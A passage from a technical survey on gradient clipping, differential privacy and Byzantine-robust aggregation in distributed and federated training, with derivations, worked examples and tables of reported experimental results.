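Centred clipping also suits networks without a server, in which each device exchanges parameters with its neighbours. A device can use its own parameters as the centre, clip each neighbour's difference from them, and add up the results. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2025), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, measure the error of such a sum against the average squared length of the honest differences instead of their variance. They require the squared error to be at most ρ·b times the weighted sum of the squared honest differences, where b is the total weight of the bad neighbours and ρ is now a constant. The calculation above gives ρ = 1 for clipping with an ideal threshold, and the paper has a practical rule with ρ = 2. Without a server, the network can tolerate a smaller share of bad devices, and the limit is 1/3 instead of 1/2 if all devices are connected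 to one another.

### The link to differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one person's record from the output of an algorithm. A randomised algorithm A is (α, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set O of outputs,

P[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^α · P[A(D′) ∈ O] + δ.

The usual letter for α is ε, but here ε stands for the contamination fraction. The standard way to achieve privacy is to add random noise in proportion to the global sensitivity, which is the largest distance the output can move when one record changes in any possible dataset. The global sensitivity of the average of clipped gradients is 2c/n, the bound on one example's effect in one step.

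Avella Medina and colleagues choose the amount of noise using a number μ. Detecting a change in one record from the output should be at least as hard as telling from a single draw whether a normal variable with variance 1 has mean 0 or mean μ. For K steps of training, it is enough to add normal noise with standard deviation 2c√K/(μn) to each coordinate of the clipped average. With c = 1, n = 1,000, K = 100 and μ = 1, the standard deviation is 0.02. For a million parameters, the noise vector then has length about 20, while the clipped average has length at most 1. With a million examples instead of 1,000, the noise length falls to about 0.02.

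Gross-error sensitivity measures the largest effect of adding a tiny weight at one point to a particular distribution, while global sensitivity measures the largest effect of changing one whole record in the worst possible dataset. The two nearly agree for the clipped mean, whose gross-error sensitivity is at most 2c at every distribution. They differ greatly for the median. On normal data, one value among n moves the median by about 1.25σ/n. But if three of five values are C and two are −C, changing one C to −C moves the median from C to −C.

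Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, worked out this worst case for several aggregation rules. They assume that honest clients send vectors of length at most C and ask how far the output can move when one honest client's vector changes while up to f bad clients are present. The same arrangement of three vectors against two shows that the output of Krum and of the geometric median can move by 2C, the diameter of the ball that contains the honest vectors.

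| Aggregation rule | Largest shift from replacing one honest client | With n = 1,000 and f = 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, no bad clients | 2C/n | 0.002C |
| Trimmed mean | 2C/(n − 2f) | 0.004C |
| Centred clipping, threshold τ | 2τ/n | 0.002τ |
| Geometric median | 2C | 2C |
| Krum | 2C | 2C |
| Coordinate-wise median | at least 2C, listed as 2C√d | at least 2C |

The trimmed mean does well because a change in one client's value moves the average of the n − 2f retained values by at most 1/(n − 2f) of that change. Adding clients therefore reduces the noise for the trimmed mean and centred clipping, but not for the other three robust rules.

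Xiang and colleagues trained image classifiers on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with 1,000 clients, 250 of them bad. Without privacy noise, the trimmed mean and centred clipping were both among the best rules. With noise, they were the only robust rules in the table that reached useful accuracy, and the trimmed mean did better. The noise for centred clipping depends on τ, which Xiang and colleagues set by a common heuristic that can make τ much larger than C. They also average each client's vector with the previous noisy aggregate, which gets weight β, and this multiplies the sensitivity by 1 − β.

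An estimator with a poor worst case can still be private with little noise if the noise depends on the actual data. Avella-Medina does this for M-estimators by adding normal noise with standard deviation

γ · 5√(2·log n·log(2/δ))/(αn)

in each coordinate, where γ is the gross-error sensitivity on the observed sample. For n = 1,000, α = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, this is 0.071γ, about 70 times the effect of one example. The method needs a large enough sample and the conditions on M. Because a user of private data cannot inspect it to check these conditions, Avella-Medina mentions the option of letting the algorithm return "No Reply" when they fail.

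Chaudhuri and Hsu proved that some dependence on γ is unavoidable. If α is below 0.35 and δ is small enough, then for any differentially private estimator and any distribution F, the expected error is at least ρ/16 times the gross-error sensitivity at contamination size ρ, either at F or at some distribution within distance ρ of F. Here ρ is ln 2/(2α), rounded up to a whole number, divided by n. With α = 0.1 and n = 1,000, ρ is 0.004. The theorem includes nearby distributions because an algorithm could ignore the data and always return the right answer for F. Under the strictest form of privacy, with δ = 0, the error must also grow with the range of values the estimate might take, even if the gross-error sensitivity is finite.

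Privacy does not guarantee bounded influence, however. Avella-Medina shows that an estimator with clipped gradients can stay private while its threshold c grows with the sample size, as long as c·log n/(α√n) goes to zero. A threshold of n^(1/4) satisfies this condition. With that threshold, 1% of bad examples can shift the estimate of a mean with σ = 1 by about 0.1 when n = 10,000 and by about 1 when n is 100 million, even though the noise needed to hide one example shrinks over the same range.

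## Choosing the clipping threshold: bias, heavy tails and computing cost

Clipping limits the effect of a bad example, but it also shifts the point at which training settles. Raising the threshold c reduces this shift but weakens the protection.

*Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD* (Chen, Wu and Hong, 2020) gives an example with three data points, −3, −3 and 9, and the loss (θ − x)²/2. The minimum is at the mean, 1, where the gradients are 4, 4 and −8. Clipping at c = 1 changes them to 1, 1 and −1, and their average of 1/3 pushes θ away from the minimum. For any c up to 8, training settles at θ = −3 + c/2. If the 9 is genuine, the error is 3.5 at c = 1, 2 at c = 4 and zero at c = 8. If the 9 is corrupt, the right answer is −3 and the errors at the same thresholds are 0.5, 2 and 4.

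### A bias that shrinks with c but never vanishes

In this example, c = 8 removes the bias because no gradient at the minimum is longer than 8. Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich (2023) proved in *Revisiting Gradient Clipping* that no fixed c removes the bias for every problem. Let σ² bound the variance of one gradient, summed over all coordinates. For any c up to 2σ, there is a problem on which clipped training settles only where the true gradient has length at least σ/12. For any larger c, there is a problem on which this length is at least σ²/(6c).

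The construction has one parameter θ, and an example's gradient is θ + a with small probability q and θ otherwise, where a is large. Training with clipping threshold c settles at θ = −qc/(1 − q), where the true gradient is q(a − c/(1 − q)). If a = 2c and q is chosen to give variance σ², then q is about σ²/(4c²) and the remaining gradient is about σ²/(4c). With σ = 1 and c = 10, the rare gradient has length 20, appears about once in 400 examples, and leaves a true gradient of about 0.025. Doubling c does not solve the problem in general, because another dataset with the same variance can contain a gradient of length 40 once in 1,600 examples.

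The bias cannot be much larger than this. Clipping shortens a gradient g by at most ‖g‖²/(4c), the inequality used to derive the best threshold for centred clipping. So where the true gradient is zero, the average clipped gradient has length at most σ²/(4c). Koloskova and colleagues prove a matching result for whole training runs, where the true gradient falls to order min(σ, σ²/c) given small enough steps and enough time.

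A smaller learning rate does not reduce this bias, and neither does a larger batch, because averaging more clipped gradients does not change their bias. If every example has the same gradient, clipping causes no bias and only slows training, since each step moves the parameters by at most ηc.

The bound also suggests a value for c when a share ε of the vectors is bad. Where the true gradient of the honest data is zero, the honest examples contribute an error of at most σ²/(4c) and the bad ones at most εc. The sum is smallest at

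c = σ/(2√ε), where it equals σ√ε.

For ε = 0.01, this gives c = 5σ and an error of at most 0.1σ. In one dimension, that is about twice the smallest error any estimator can guarantee when only the variance is bounded, which is 0.05σ. For a whole gradient, σ is the typical length of the noise vector, so the error bound still grows with the square root of the number of parameters.

Clipping may cause no bias in models with enough parameters to fit every training example. Lobanov and Koloskova (2026), in *Avoiding Bias in Clipped SGD for Overparameterized Models under Generalized Smoothness*, assume that the mean squared length of an example's gradient is at most ρ times the squared length of the true gradient, so the noise disappears as training converges. They prove that clipping then causes no bias if the batch has at least 72(ρ − 1) examples, or 648 for ρ = 10. Their method clips the average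 gradient of the batch, but per-example clipping is similar in that if every example's gradient is zero at some point, every clipped gradient is zero there too. However, a model that fits every training example also fits the mislabelled ones, so clipping has not stopped them from influencing the model.

### Why symmetric noise removes much of the bias

If a noise vector ξ is exactly as likely as −ξ, clipping causes no bias where the true gradient is zero, as with symmetric errors in linear regression. Where the true gradient g is not zero, two examples with opposite noise have gradients g + ξ and g − ξ. If one of them points against g, the other is longer and points along g more strongly, so the clipped pair never pulls backwards on average. Chen and colleagues turn this into a bound on the average progress along g:

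E⟨g, clip_c(g + ξ)⟩ ≥ ‖g‖ · min(‖g‖, 3c/4) · P(‖ξ‖ < c/4).

Clipping then slows training but does not change where it converges. The probability on the right-hand side is close to zero unless c is several times the typical length of the noise, so for small thresholds the bound gives only a weak guarantee on training speed.

To test whether real gradients are symmetric, Chen and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with a clipping threshold of c = 1 and privacy noise. They projected the per-example gradients onto random two-dimensional planes. The projections were lopsided before training and became more symmetric over the epochs. This is fairly weak evidence of symmetry, because a random projection adds up many coordinates, and such sums tend to look symmetric even when the individual coordinates are not. Chen and colleagues also mention earlier work in which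 recurrent language models did best with a threshold around 10, and suggest that gradients may be less symmetric in some models.

One proposal for asymmetric noise is to add normal noise of standard deviation k to each gradient before clipping it. The bias then falls in proportion to 1/k², but the variance of each step rises.

### Heavy-tailed noise

Here, a gradient distribution has heavy tails if its p-th moment is finite for some p between 1 and 2 but its variance may be infinite. Suppose a gradient's length exceeds u with probability u^(−1.5) for every u above 1. The longest of 1,000 such gradients typically has length around 100, so it contributes about 0.1 to the average. For n gradients, this contribution shrinks as n^(−1/3), which is slower than the usual n^(−1/2) rate for the error of an average.

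Nobile and Grohs (2026), in *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping*, assume that E‖g‖^p ≤ σ^p and clip the k-th example of the batch at σk^(1/p). The first example has threshold σ, and with p = 1.5 the 64th has threshold 16σ. They prove that the expected squared distance between the clipped average and the true gradient is at most

8σ² · n^(−2(p−1)/p).

The proof bounds the bias and the variance separately. Clipping example k at c_k changes its mean by at most E‖g‖^p/c_k^(p−1), which is at most σ·k^(−(p−1)/p). The average of these changes over the batch is at most 2σ·n^(−(p−1)/p), and squaring it gives half of the bound. The squared length of a clipped gradient is at most ‖g‖^p·c_k^(2−p), and its expectation is at most σ²·k^((2−p)/p). Summing these expectations over the batch and dividing by n² gives a variance term of the same order, which Nobile and Grohs bound by the other half.

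With p = 2 the bound is 8σ²/n, so halving the root-mean-square error takes four times as many examples. It takes eight times as many with p = 1.5 and 64 times as many with p = 1.2. When these thresholds are used in training with any learning rate below 1/L, the average squared gradient norm falls to the same level, 8σ²n^(−2(p−1)/p), plus a term that shrinks with the number of steps. With a suitable batch size, the number of examples needed matches the known lower bound for heavy-tailed noise. The assumption is fairly strong, because σ has to bound the moment of the whole gradient at every θ, not just of its noise. A quadratic loss on an unbounded parameter space violates it.

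In *Weak-L^α Noise, Strong Guarantees*, Nekrasova, Sidorov and colleagues (2026) assume only that the noise exceeds length u with probability at most (σ/u)^p. The example with exponent 1.5 satisfies this for p = 1.5, although its 1.5th moment is infinite. A theorem based on moments would have to use a smaller exponent, say 1.4, and would give a slower rate. For smooth convex losses and K steps of one example each, Nekrasova and colleagues prove that the excess loss falls as K^(−(p−1)/p), up to logarithms, if the clipping threshold is set to suit the length of the run.

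They also show that a fixed threshold c introduces a bias of order at most σ^p/c^(p−1), so with p = 1.5 a fourfold increase in c only halves the bound. For every fixed c, there is a convex problem on which neither the parameters at any step nor their average gets close to the minimum in expectation, whatever step sizes the user sets in advance. A threshold proportional to K^(1/p), constant within each run but larger for longer runs, restores the convergence rate.

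These growing thresholds limit the effect of rare honest outliers, but they protect less well against a fixed share of bad data. In a batch of 1,000 with p = 1.5, the last ten examples have thresholds of about 100σ. If those ten are bad and point the same way, they can move the average by about σ.

### When clipping helps at first and hurts later

If the variance is finite, clipping has less to offer. Suvorikova, Gladin and colleagues (2026), in *Clipped or Unclipped?*, study averaged gradient descent, which returns the mean of the parameter values visited during training. They bound its error with probability 1 − δ after N steps. If some moment p above 2 is finite, the unclipped bound has a main term that behaves like normal noise and a smaller term for rare large gradients, proportional to δ^(−1/p)·N^(−(1−1/p)). Clipping at

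c = M·(N/log(4/δ))^(1/p),

where M^p bounds the p-th moment of the gradient's length, replaces the power of 1/δ in the smaller term with a logarithm. The main term stays the same. When only the variance is finite, clipping improves the main term itself. For a failure probability of 0.001, the factor falls from about 32 to about 3, leaving out constants.

A fixed threshold can raise the variance of the averaged parameter even when it causes no bias. For a one-parameter quadratic loss with normal noise, their formula implies that the variance rises by 11% when clipping at one standard deviation and by 1% when clipping at two. This happens because clipping weakens the pull back to the minimum by more than it reduces the noise.

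The choice of c also depends on how long training runs. Suvorikova and colleagues trained a click predictor on 12.4 million logged impressions from an online shop's recommendation system. They weighted each impression to make the log resemble one from a system that shows items at random, and the largest weight was 12,500. They chose c = 5 on separate runs and kept it fixed. At the run length used to choose c, the 95th percentile of the clipped method's excess error was 0.63 times that of unclipped training. The ratio was 0.79 after 4.2 million steps and 1.89 after 33.6 million. Early in training, the error came mostly from noise, which clipping reduced, but later it came mostly from bias, because clipping shifts the point to which training converges.

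### Accuracy and computing cost in neural networks

Nobile and Grohs tested per-example clipping on AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, using CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained for 300 epochs with a batch size of 64.

| Method | Test accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 58.0% | 119 min |
| Clipping the batch average, c = 15 | 58.8% | 122 min |
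| Clipping each example, c = 45 | 64.6% | 162 min |

Per-example clipping justified its extra time, having already reached 64.4% validation accuracy after 119 minutes, against 58.9% for the others. About 11 of the 64 gradients in each batch exceeded the threshold, which suggests that a few very long gradients had been disturbing the updates. Batch clipping changed only about 0.13% of the steps, because the average of 64 gradients is much shorter than the longest of them. Per-example clipping also raised training accuracy from 81.0% to 88.9%, so the gain comes at least partly from better optimisation.

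In this run, Nobile and Grohs kept c constant at 45 instead of using the thresholds from the theorem. After 40 epochs, validation accuracy was 60.2% with the constant threshold, 59.4% with the best growing threshold and 57.4% without clipping. Since 45 was the largest value they tried, a higher constant might do better.

Per-example clipping needs more computing resources because ordinary training never computes the individual gradients. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients, sums them as it goes. For GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, storing 512 separate gradients at four bytes per number would take about 254 gigabytes. Ghost clipping avoids storing them by computing only their lengths. In a fully connected layer that processes one input vector per example, an example's gradient is the outer product of two vectors that backpropagation already produces,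 so its length is the product of their lengths. With a method of this kind, training AlexNet with per-example clipping took about 1.3 times as long as with batch clipping. On GPT-2, the extra time outweighed the gain from per-example clipping.

Clipping groups of examples takes less computation than clipping each example. Large models are often trained by splitting each batch into mini-batches and adding up their gradients, which is called gradient accumulation. Nobile and Grohs trained GPT-2 for 5,000 steps on 64 mini-batches of eight sequences per step, and clipped each mini-batch gradient at 1.0 instead of clipping only the total. This lowered the final validation loss by 0.009, 0.006 and 0.009 at three learning rates, and took about 1.3% more time on a single processor. These gains are small compared with the 0.057 reduction in loss from raising the learning rate from 0.0006 to 0.001.

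Mini-batch clipping also limits influence less tightly than per-example clipping. Replacing one sequence can move the average of 64 clipped mini-batch gradients by up to 2c/64, eight times the 2c/512 limit when each sequence is clipped. Also, 64 bad sequences, one in each mini-batch, are enough to affect all 64 gradients.

### Thresholds that follow a quantile

Gradient lengths change during training, so some methods set c at each step to a quantile of the current lengths, such as the median. Shulgin (2026), in *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning*, plots such thresholds for six federated-learning tasks. They rose, fell or changed direction during training, depending on the task, so no single constant would have matched them.

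Setting the threshold at a quantile of the gradient lengths adapts it to their scale but does not remove the bias. In the earlier example with points −3, −3 and 9, clipping at the median length gives a threshold of θ + 3 when θ is a little above −3. The two short gradients equal θ + 3, and the long one is clipped to −(θ + 3). Their average is (θ + 3)/3, so gradient descent moves θ down to −3. The threshold shrinks along with the majority's gradients, so the third point never has enough weight to keep θ away from −3. Shulgin finds that the bias remains at any fixed quantile, but that a schedule changing both the quantile and the step size over time removes it. This schedule reaches the best possible rate for non-convex losses with heavy-tailed noise, up to logarithmic factors.

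Bad data can also corrupt the quantile. If c is the 95th percentile of the lengths and 10% of the vectors are bad and very long, c is the length of a bad vector, and clipping no longer bounds their influence. The quantile level therefore has to be below 1 − ε, where ε is the fraction of bad vectors.

### Wrong labels

Standard gradient clipping does not in general make a classifier robust to wrong labels, even though mislabelled examples often have large gradients. Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2020) proved this in *Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?* They also proved that a variant of clipping that amounts to changing the loss function does provide this robustness.

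Clipping can reduce the effect of wrong labels in logistic regression, but not always. Suppose every example has the same input x, of length 2, the true label is always 1, and 30% of the labels are wrong. Without clipping, the model learns to predict 1 with probability 0.7. With c = 1 the probability is 0.79, and with c = 0.1 it is 0.98. Clipping makes the examples' influence more equal, which moves the prediction towards the majority label. Clipping caused the same overconfidence earlier with genuine labels, but here it brings the model closer to the truth. When inputs vary, a majority of correct labels no longer guarantees the right result, because a correctly labelled example's gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident, while a wrongly labelled example's clipped gradient stays at length c.

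Gollapudi, Bertino and Oh (2026), in *Understanding Clipping in Zeroth-Order Optimization*, found a clear benefit in a different setting, zeroth-order optimisation, which avoids backpropagation and the memory it needs. The method moves the parameters slightly forwards and backwards along a random direction, estimates each example's slope from the change in its loss, and multiplies the average slope by that direction. Per-example clipping limits each slope to between −c and c. On average, this multiplies an example's gradient g by 2Φ(c/‖g‖) − 1, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A gradient ten times as long as c gets a weight of 0.08, close to the 0.1 from ordinary clipping.

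They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. With 30% of the training labels wrong, test accuracy was 73.7% with clipping and 68.1% without. Clipping gave no advantage once half the labels were wrong. At moderate noise, mislabelled examples exceeded the threshold much more often than clean ones. Clipping also helped on the original data, perhaps because it also contains mislabelled and ambiguous examples. Removing the 10% of examples with the highest loss and retraining without clipping gave a similar gain.

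The two results are compatible because one rules out a general guarantee and the other measures a benefit on particular data. They also concern different methods. In zeroth-order training, clipping also limits the noise from the random direction, which allows higher learning rates. With ordinary gradients on the original SNLI data, per-example clipping raised accuracy only from 87.8% to 88.2%, and batch clipping reached 88.6%. Gollapudi and colleagues did not add wrong labels when training with ordinary gradients, so we cannot tell from their experiment how much per-example clipping helps with wrong labels in that setting.

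Clipping worsened calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On SNLI, the average gap between the two was 0.02 without clipping and 0.11 to 0.14 with it. Test loss was also higher with clipping, even though accuracy improved.

### Setting c and checking it

These results suggest the following procedure.

1. Decide what to clip. Clip each example if the extra computing time is affordable, and otherwise the smallest mini-batches available.
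2. Record the lengths of individual gradients in a few batches at several stages of training. Let s be their root-mean-square length late in training.
3. If a share ε of the data may be bad, start from c = s/(2√ε), using robust estimates of s if bad examples may already be in the sample. If the aim is only to control rare long gradients, start with a value that clips a minority of the examples, as in the AlexNet run.
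4. Tune c together with the learning rate η. When most gradients exceed c, the length of a step depends mainly on the product ηc, so lowering c without raising η also slows training.
5. Choose c again whenever the planned run becomes much longer, and include larger values in the search.

The most direct check for bias is to compare the average gradient with and without clipping over a large sample at the end of training. If the clipped average is close to zero but the norm of the unclipped average is much larger than its sampling error, clipping has changed where training converged. This is the intended effect if the examples above the threshold c are mostly corrupt or mislabelled, but c is too small if they are mostly genuine examples from rare classes.

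If c is too small, the training loss can also stop falling no matter how far the learning rate drops, and the validation loss can rise while accuracy holds steady. If c is too large, almost no gradients exceed it, the results match unclipped training, and a few examples still account for most of the length of a batch's gradient.

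## When honest workers hold different data

Robust aggregation rules limit the influence of vectors that lie far from the rest, but an honest worker's gradient can be an outlier simply because its data are unusual. For example, a hospital that treats mostly rare cases sends unusual gradients at every step, and the server cannot distinguish them from an attack from the vectors alone. A rule that discards outliers therefore also discards gradients from honest workers with unusual data.

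Suppose ten honest workers each have the loss (θ − a)²/2, where a is 0 for seven of them and 10 for the other three. Their average loss is lowest at θ = 3. There are no attackers, but the server guards against up to two. Seven workers send the gradient θ and three send θ − 10, so the median gradient is θ, and training with the median settles at 0, just as it would without the three workers. The geometric median equals the median in one dimension, and Krum returns a majority vector, so both also settle at 0. The trimmed mean drops two values from each end, keeps five from the majority and one from the minority, and settles at 1.67. Larger batches would not reduce these errors, because the gradients are already exact.

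Some caution is reasonable because the honest optimum depends on which workers are bad. With at most two bad workers, it ranges from 1.25, if two of the three unusual workers are bad, to 3.75, if two of the majority are. The median's answer of 0 is outside this range, so caution alone does not justify it.

### Skewed gradients from identical data

The median, the geometric median and Krum can miss the optimum even when all workers draw examples from the same distribution. In the simplest example that Karimireddy and colleagues give, an odd number of workers each send +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true mean is 0, but the median and Krum return +1 or −1 however many workers there are. These errors cancel over many steps because the two values are equally likely. If −1 instead has probability 0.6, the errors no longer cancel, because the mean is −0.2 but with many workers the median is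 −1 at almost every step.

Gradients cluster by class in the same way, because two examples of the same class have much more similar gradients than two examples of different classes. This explains why median-based rules learned only the two most common digits in the earlier MNIST run without an attacker.

A skewed distribution with a single peak can cause the same failure. Karimireddy and colleagues use the density 3/x⁴ for x ≥ 1, which has mean 1.5 and median 1.26. With the loss (θ − x)²/2, training with the median settles at 1.26 instead of 1.5, and the loss there is 0.03 above its minimum. With many workers, 10% trimming settles at 1.34, and Krum settles at about 1.31 if the server is set to tolerate 10% bad workers. Adding more workers does not remove these errors.

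Averaging more examples per worker closes these gaps because averages of many examples are less skewed. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore consider these rules adequate for standard image tasks with large batches, but advise caution with small batches, imbalanced classes or language data. Larger batches do not close the gap for the ten workers above, because their data differ.

### The error that no rule can avoid

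Part of the loss is unavoidable with any protection against bad workers. The robustness coefficient κ*, the worst-case ratio of squared error to honest variance, is at least f/(n − 2f) for every rule. The proof uses n − f identical vectors and f others at a different point. A rule with finite κ* must then return the majority's vector, whether the other f workers are bad or honest.

The same arrangement limits what training can achieve. Let each worker's loss be μ(θ − a)²/2, with a = 0 for n − f workers and a = h for the other f. The honest optimum is 0 if the f workers at h are bad, and hf/(n − f) if f of the workers at 0 are bad. The server receives the same gradients in both cases at every step, so it ends at the same θ, which misses one of the two optima by at least half the distance between them. At that distance the honest gradient has length at least μhf/(2(n − f)). In the case where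 honest workers disagree, the variance between their gradients is G² = μ²h²f(n − 2f)/(n − f)². Combining the two gives

squared length of the remaining honest gradient ≥ (G²/4) · f/(n − 2f).

Gaucher and colleagues state the same bound for every distributed algorithm. For n = 20 and f = 4, it is 0.083G². The earlier guarantee of 4κG² gives 1.33G² for a rule with the smallest possible κ, which is 16 times larger. Using each worker's past gradients helps against attacks that hide in random noise, but it does not lower this error, because the past gradients are also the same in both cases.

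These formulas assume that the variance between honest gradients never exceeds G². Often it grows with the average gradient, up to G² plus B² times that gradient's squared length. Gaucher and colleagues report that no algorithm can then give a useful guarantee if f/n is above 1/(B² + 2). Suppose only four of 16 honest workers have data relevant to some parameter, and the other twelve send 0 for it. Four bad workers can imitate the first four but pull towards a different value. The server then receives two conflicting groups of equal size and has no way to identify the honest one. Here B² = 3, so the threshold is 1/5, which is the bad workers' share (4 of 20). Bad workers therefore need only match the number of honest workers with relevant data.

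### Averaging before aggregating

Two remedies make the vectors more alike before the robust rule receives them. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proposed bucketing in 2022, which is median-of-means with very small groups when the rule is the median. At each training step, the server:

1. shuffles the n vectors and splits them into groups of s;
2. averages the vectors in each group;
3. applies the robust rule to the averages.

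With ten workers in random pairs, the three unusual workers are in three different pairs with probability 2/3. Three of the five pair averages then correspond to a = 5, so the median does too. Otherwise the median corresponds to a = 0. The target averages 3.33, close to the true optimum of 3, but it switches between 0 and 5, so the steps are noisy.

As in median-of-means, one bad vector can spoil its group's average, so when bucketing averages 20 workers in pairs, five bad workers can spoil half the averages. In *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) found that rules with bucketing failed once more than four of 20 clients were bad, while the same rules without bucketing withstood at least six.

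Allouah and colleagues avoid the random groups with nearest-neighbour mixing:

1. Compute the distance between every pair of vectors.
2. Replace each vector with the average of its n − f nearest vectors, including itself.
3. Apply the robust rule to the n mixed vectors.

In the ten-worker example, f is 2, so each vector becomes an average of eight. Each majority vector becomes the average of seven majority vectors and one minority vector, which corresponds to a = 1.25. Each minority vector becomes the average of three minority and five majority vectors, which corresponds to a = 3.75. Training with the median now settles at 1.25 instead of 0, just inside the range of possible honest optima. Training with the trimmed mean still settles at 1.67.

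Mixing helps most when a few bad vectors could decide which large group of honest workers the aggregate follows. Suppose 50 honest workers send −1, 50 send +1, and one bad worker also sends +1. The honest average is 0 but the median is 1, one standard deviation away. Because of arrangements like this, Allouah and colleagues prove that κ* for the median, the geometric median and Krum is at least 1/3 with a single bad worker, however many honest workers there are. After mixing, each −1 becomes 0 and each +1 becomes 0.02, so the median is 0.02.

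The guarantee for mixing follows in three steps. Let V be the honest variance before mixing.

1. A bad vector can enter an honest vector's average only by being at least as close as the honest vector it displaces, and at most f vectors change places. The squared distance from the mixed vector to the original honest average is therefore at most 4f/(n − f) times the mean squared distance between that honest vector and the others.
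2. Averaged over the honest vectors, that mean squared distance is 2V. The average squared distance after mixing is therefore at most 8fV/(n − f). It equals the new variance V′ plus the squared shift b² of the honest average.
3. A rule with coefficient κ then errs by at most √(κV′) + b, and the square of this is at most (κ + 1)(V′ + b²).

The rule with mixing therefore has a coefficient of at most

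(8f/(n − f)) · (κ + 1).

With one bad worker among 100, mixing lowers Krum's κ* from at least 0.98 to at most 0.57. With four bad workers among 20, it raises the upper bound for the geometric median from 7.1 to 16.2, so the theorem doesn't guarantee an improvement. Mixing improves the bound only if f/n is below κ/(8 + 9κ), which is always less than 1/9. Mixing can improve the trimmed mean less in theory, because Allouah and colleagues bound its coefficient without mixing by 6f(n − f)/(n − 2f)², which is 0.06 for one bad worker among 100.

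In their experiments, mixing also helped when the share of Byzantine workers was well above 1/9. They trained a network on MNIST with 17 workers, four of them Byzantine, and divided the images so that most workers had examples of only a few of the ten digits. The table gives each method's lowest accuracy across five attacks.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
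| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

Plain averaging reached 98.0% accuracy without an attack, so even the best defence lost 19 points. Each figure is the highest accuracy during training, averaged over five runs, which makes all the methods look better. The trimmed mean alone did badly despite its good coefficient, so these bounds are a poor guide to accuracy. With bucketing, the trimmed mean equals the median, because trimming four from each end of nine averages leaves only the middle one. Under one attack, mixing lowered the geometric median's accuracy from 92.0% to 81.3%.

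### When the plain mean does better

All these rules are designed for workers that can send any vector. A worker that follows the protocol but has wrong labels can do less harm, and this can reverse the ranking.

Suppose six honest workers have a = 0 and three have a = 10, so their optimum is 3.33. A tenth worker has poisoned labels that can move its a anywhere between 0 and 10. Training with the plain mean then settles between 3 and 4, at most 0.67 from the optimum. The trimmed mean, dropping one value from each end, settles between 2.5 and 3.75, at most 0.83 from the optimum. The median settles at 0, which is 3.33 from the optimum. If the tenth worker could send any value, the mean's error would have no limit, while the other two limits would stay the same. But a positive value would have to exceed about 37 before the median had a smaller error than the mean.

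*Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends this argument to whole training runs. Let A be the largest distance from a poisoned worker's gradient to the average honest gradient, and ξ the largest such distance for an honest worker. If a share ε of the workers is poisoned, they move the plain mean by at most εA. A robust rule has an error of at most ρξ for some constant ρ, which cannot be below ε/(1 − 2ε) when ε is at most 1/3. After long training, the remaining squared gradient is of order ε²A² for the mean and ρ²ξ² for the robust rule. With one poisoned worker among ten, ε is 0.1, while the proven ρ for the trimmed mean is 1.125.

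The comparison therefore depends on whether A is much larger than ξ. A Byzantine worker can make A as large as it likes, but wrong labels can increase it only up to a limit. In softmax regression, which extends logistic regression to several classes, an example's gradient is at most twice as long as its input, whatever the label. If every worker holds a single class, honest gradients differ by a similar amount, so A and ξ are comparable. Peng and colleagues prove that in that case the mean's error has the best possible order for any share of poisoned workers. If the workers hold similar data, ξ is small and robust rules have the advantage.

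Their experiments follow this pattern. One worker in ten changed each label b to 9 − b, or to the class to which the model gave the lowest probability. In softmax regression on MNIST with evenly mixed data, the mean was clearly less accurate than the robust rules. With one class per worker, it was the most accurate, although every method was less accurate than training without an attack. Small neural networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 gave the same ranking with one class per worker, and the trimmed mean failed in that setting. At the most uneven split of MNIST tested, the mean was the most accurate at every rate of label flipping, including zero. Part of its advantage thus comes from including honest minorities in the average, which helps even without an attack.

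The mean is still not safe despite this result, because an attacker who chooses which labels to flip can come closer to the limit εA. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, found that flipping a well-chosen 5% of the labels could severely damage training with the mean, and did more harm than random flips. The attack also worked against the median and the trimmed mean. The argument for the mean also fails if the attacker controls the machine that sends the gradient.

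### Evaluations from 2026

Wang and colleagues trained on MNIST with 20 clients, six of them bad, and varied how unevenly they distributed the data. They sorted a given percentage of the images by digit before handing them out and distributed the rest at random. The table gives the lowest average accuracy across six attacks.

| Rule | 50% sorted | 60% sorted | 70% sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 86.8% | 52.8% | 9.2% |
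| Trimmed mean | 75.4% | 33.6% | 10.3% |
| Krum | 50.3% | 10.4% | 10.2% |
| Geometric median | 9.6% | 9.2% | 9.4% |
| Huber rule | 9.8% | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| Truncated-quadratic rule | 93.4% | 92.5% | 92.1% |

The first three rules fell from partly useful to no better than guessing among ten digits as the share of sorted images rose from 50% to 70%. The Huber rule, closely related to centred clipping, failed under only one attack, in which bad clients reversed the sign of their gradients. Its accuracy stayed above 80% under the other five attacks at every level in the table.

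Wang and colleagues proposed the truncated-quadratic rule, which averages only the vectors within a distance τ of the current estimate, so a distant bad vector has no influence. The rule suits some of the attacks, including one in which the bad vectors were seven times as long as the average honest gradient. At 70% sorted, the Huber rule scored about two to three points higher under two attacks whose vectors lie among the honest ones. Rejecting distant vectors works well when the attackers are farther away than the honest minorities, but the rule does not test whether they are.

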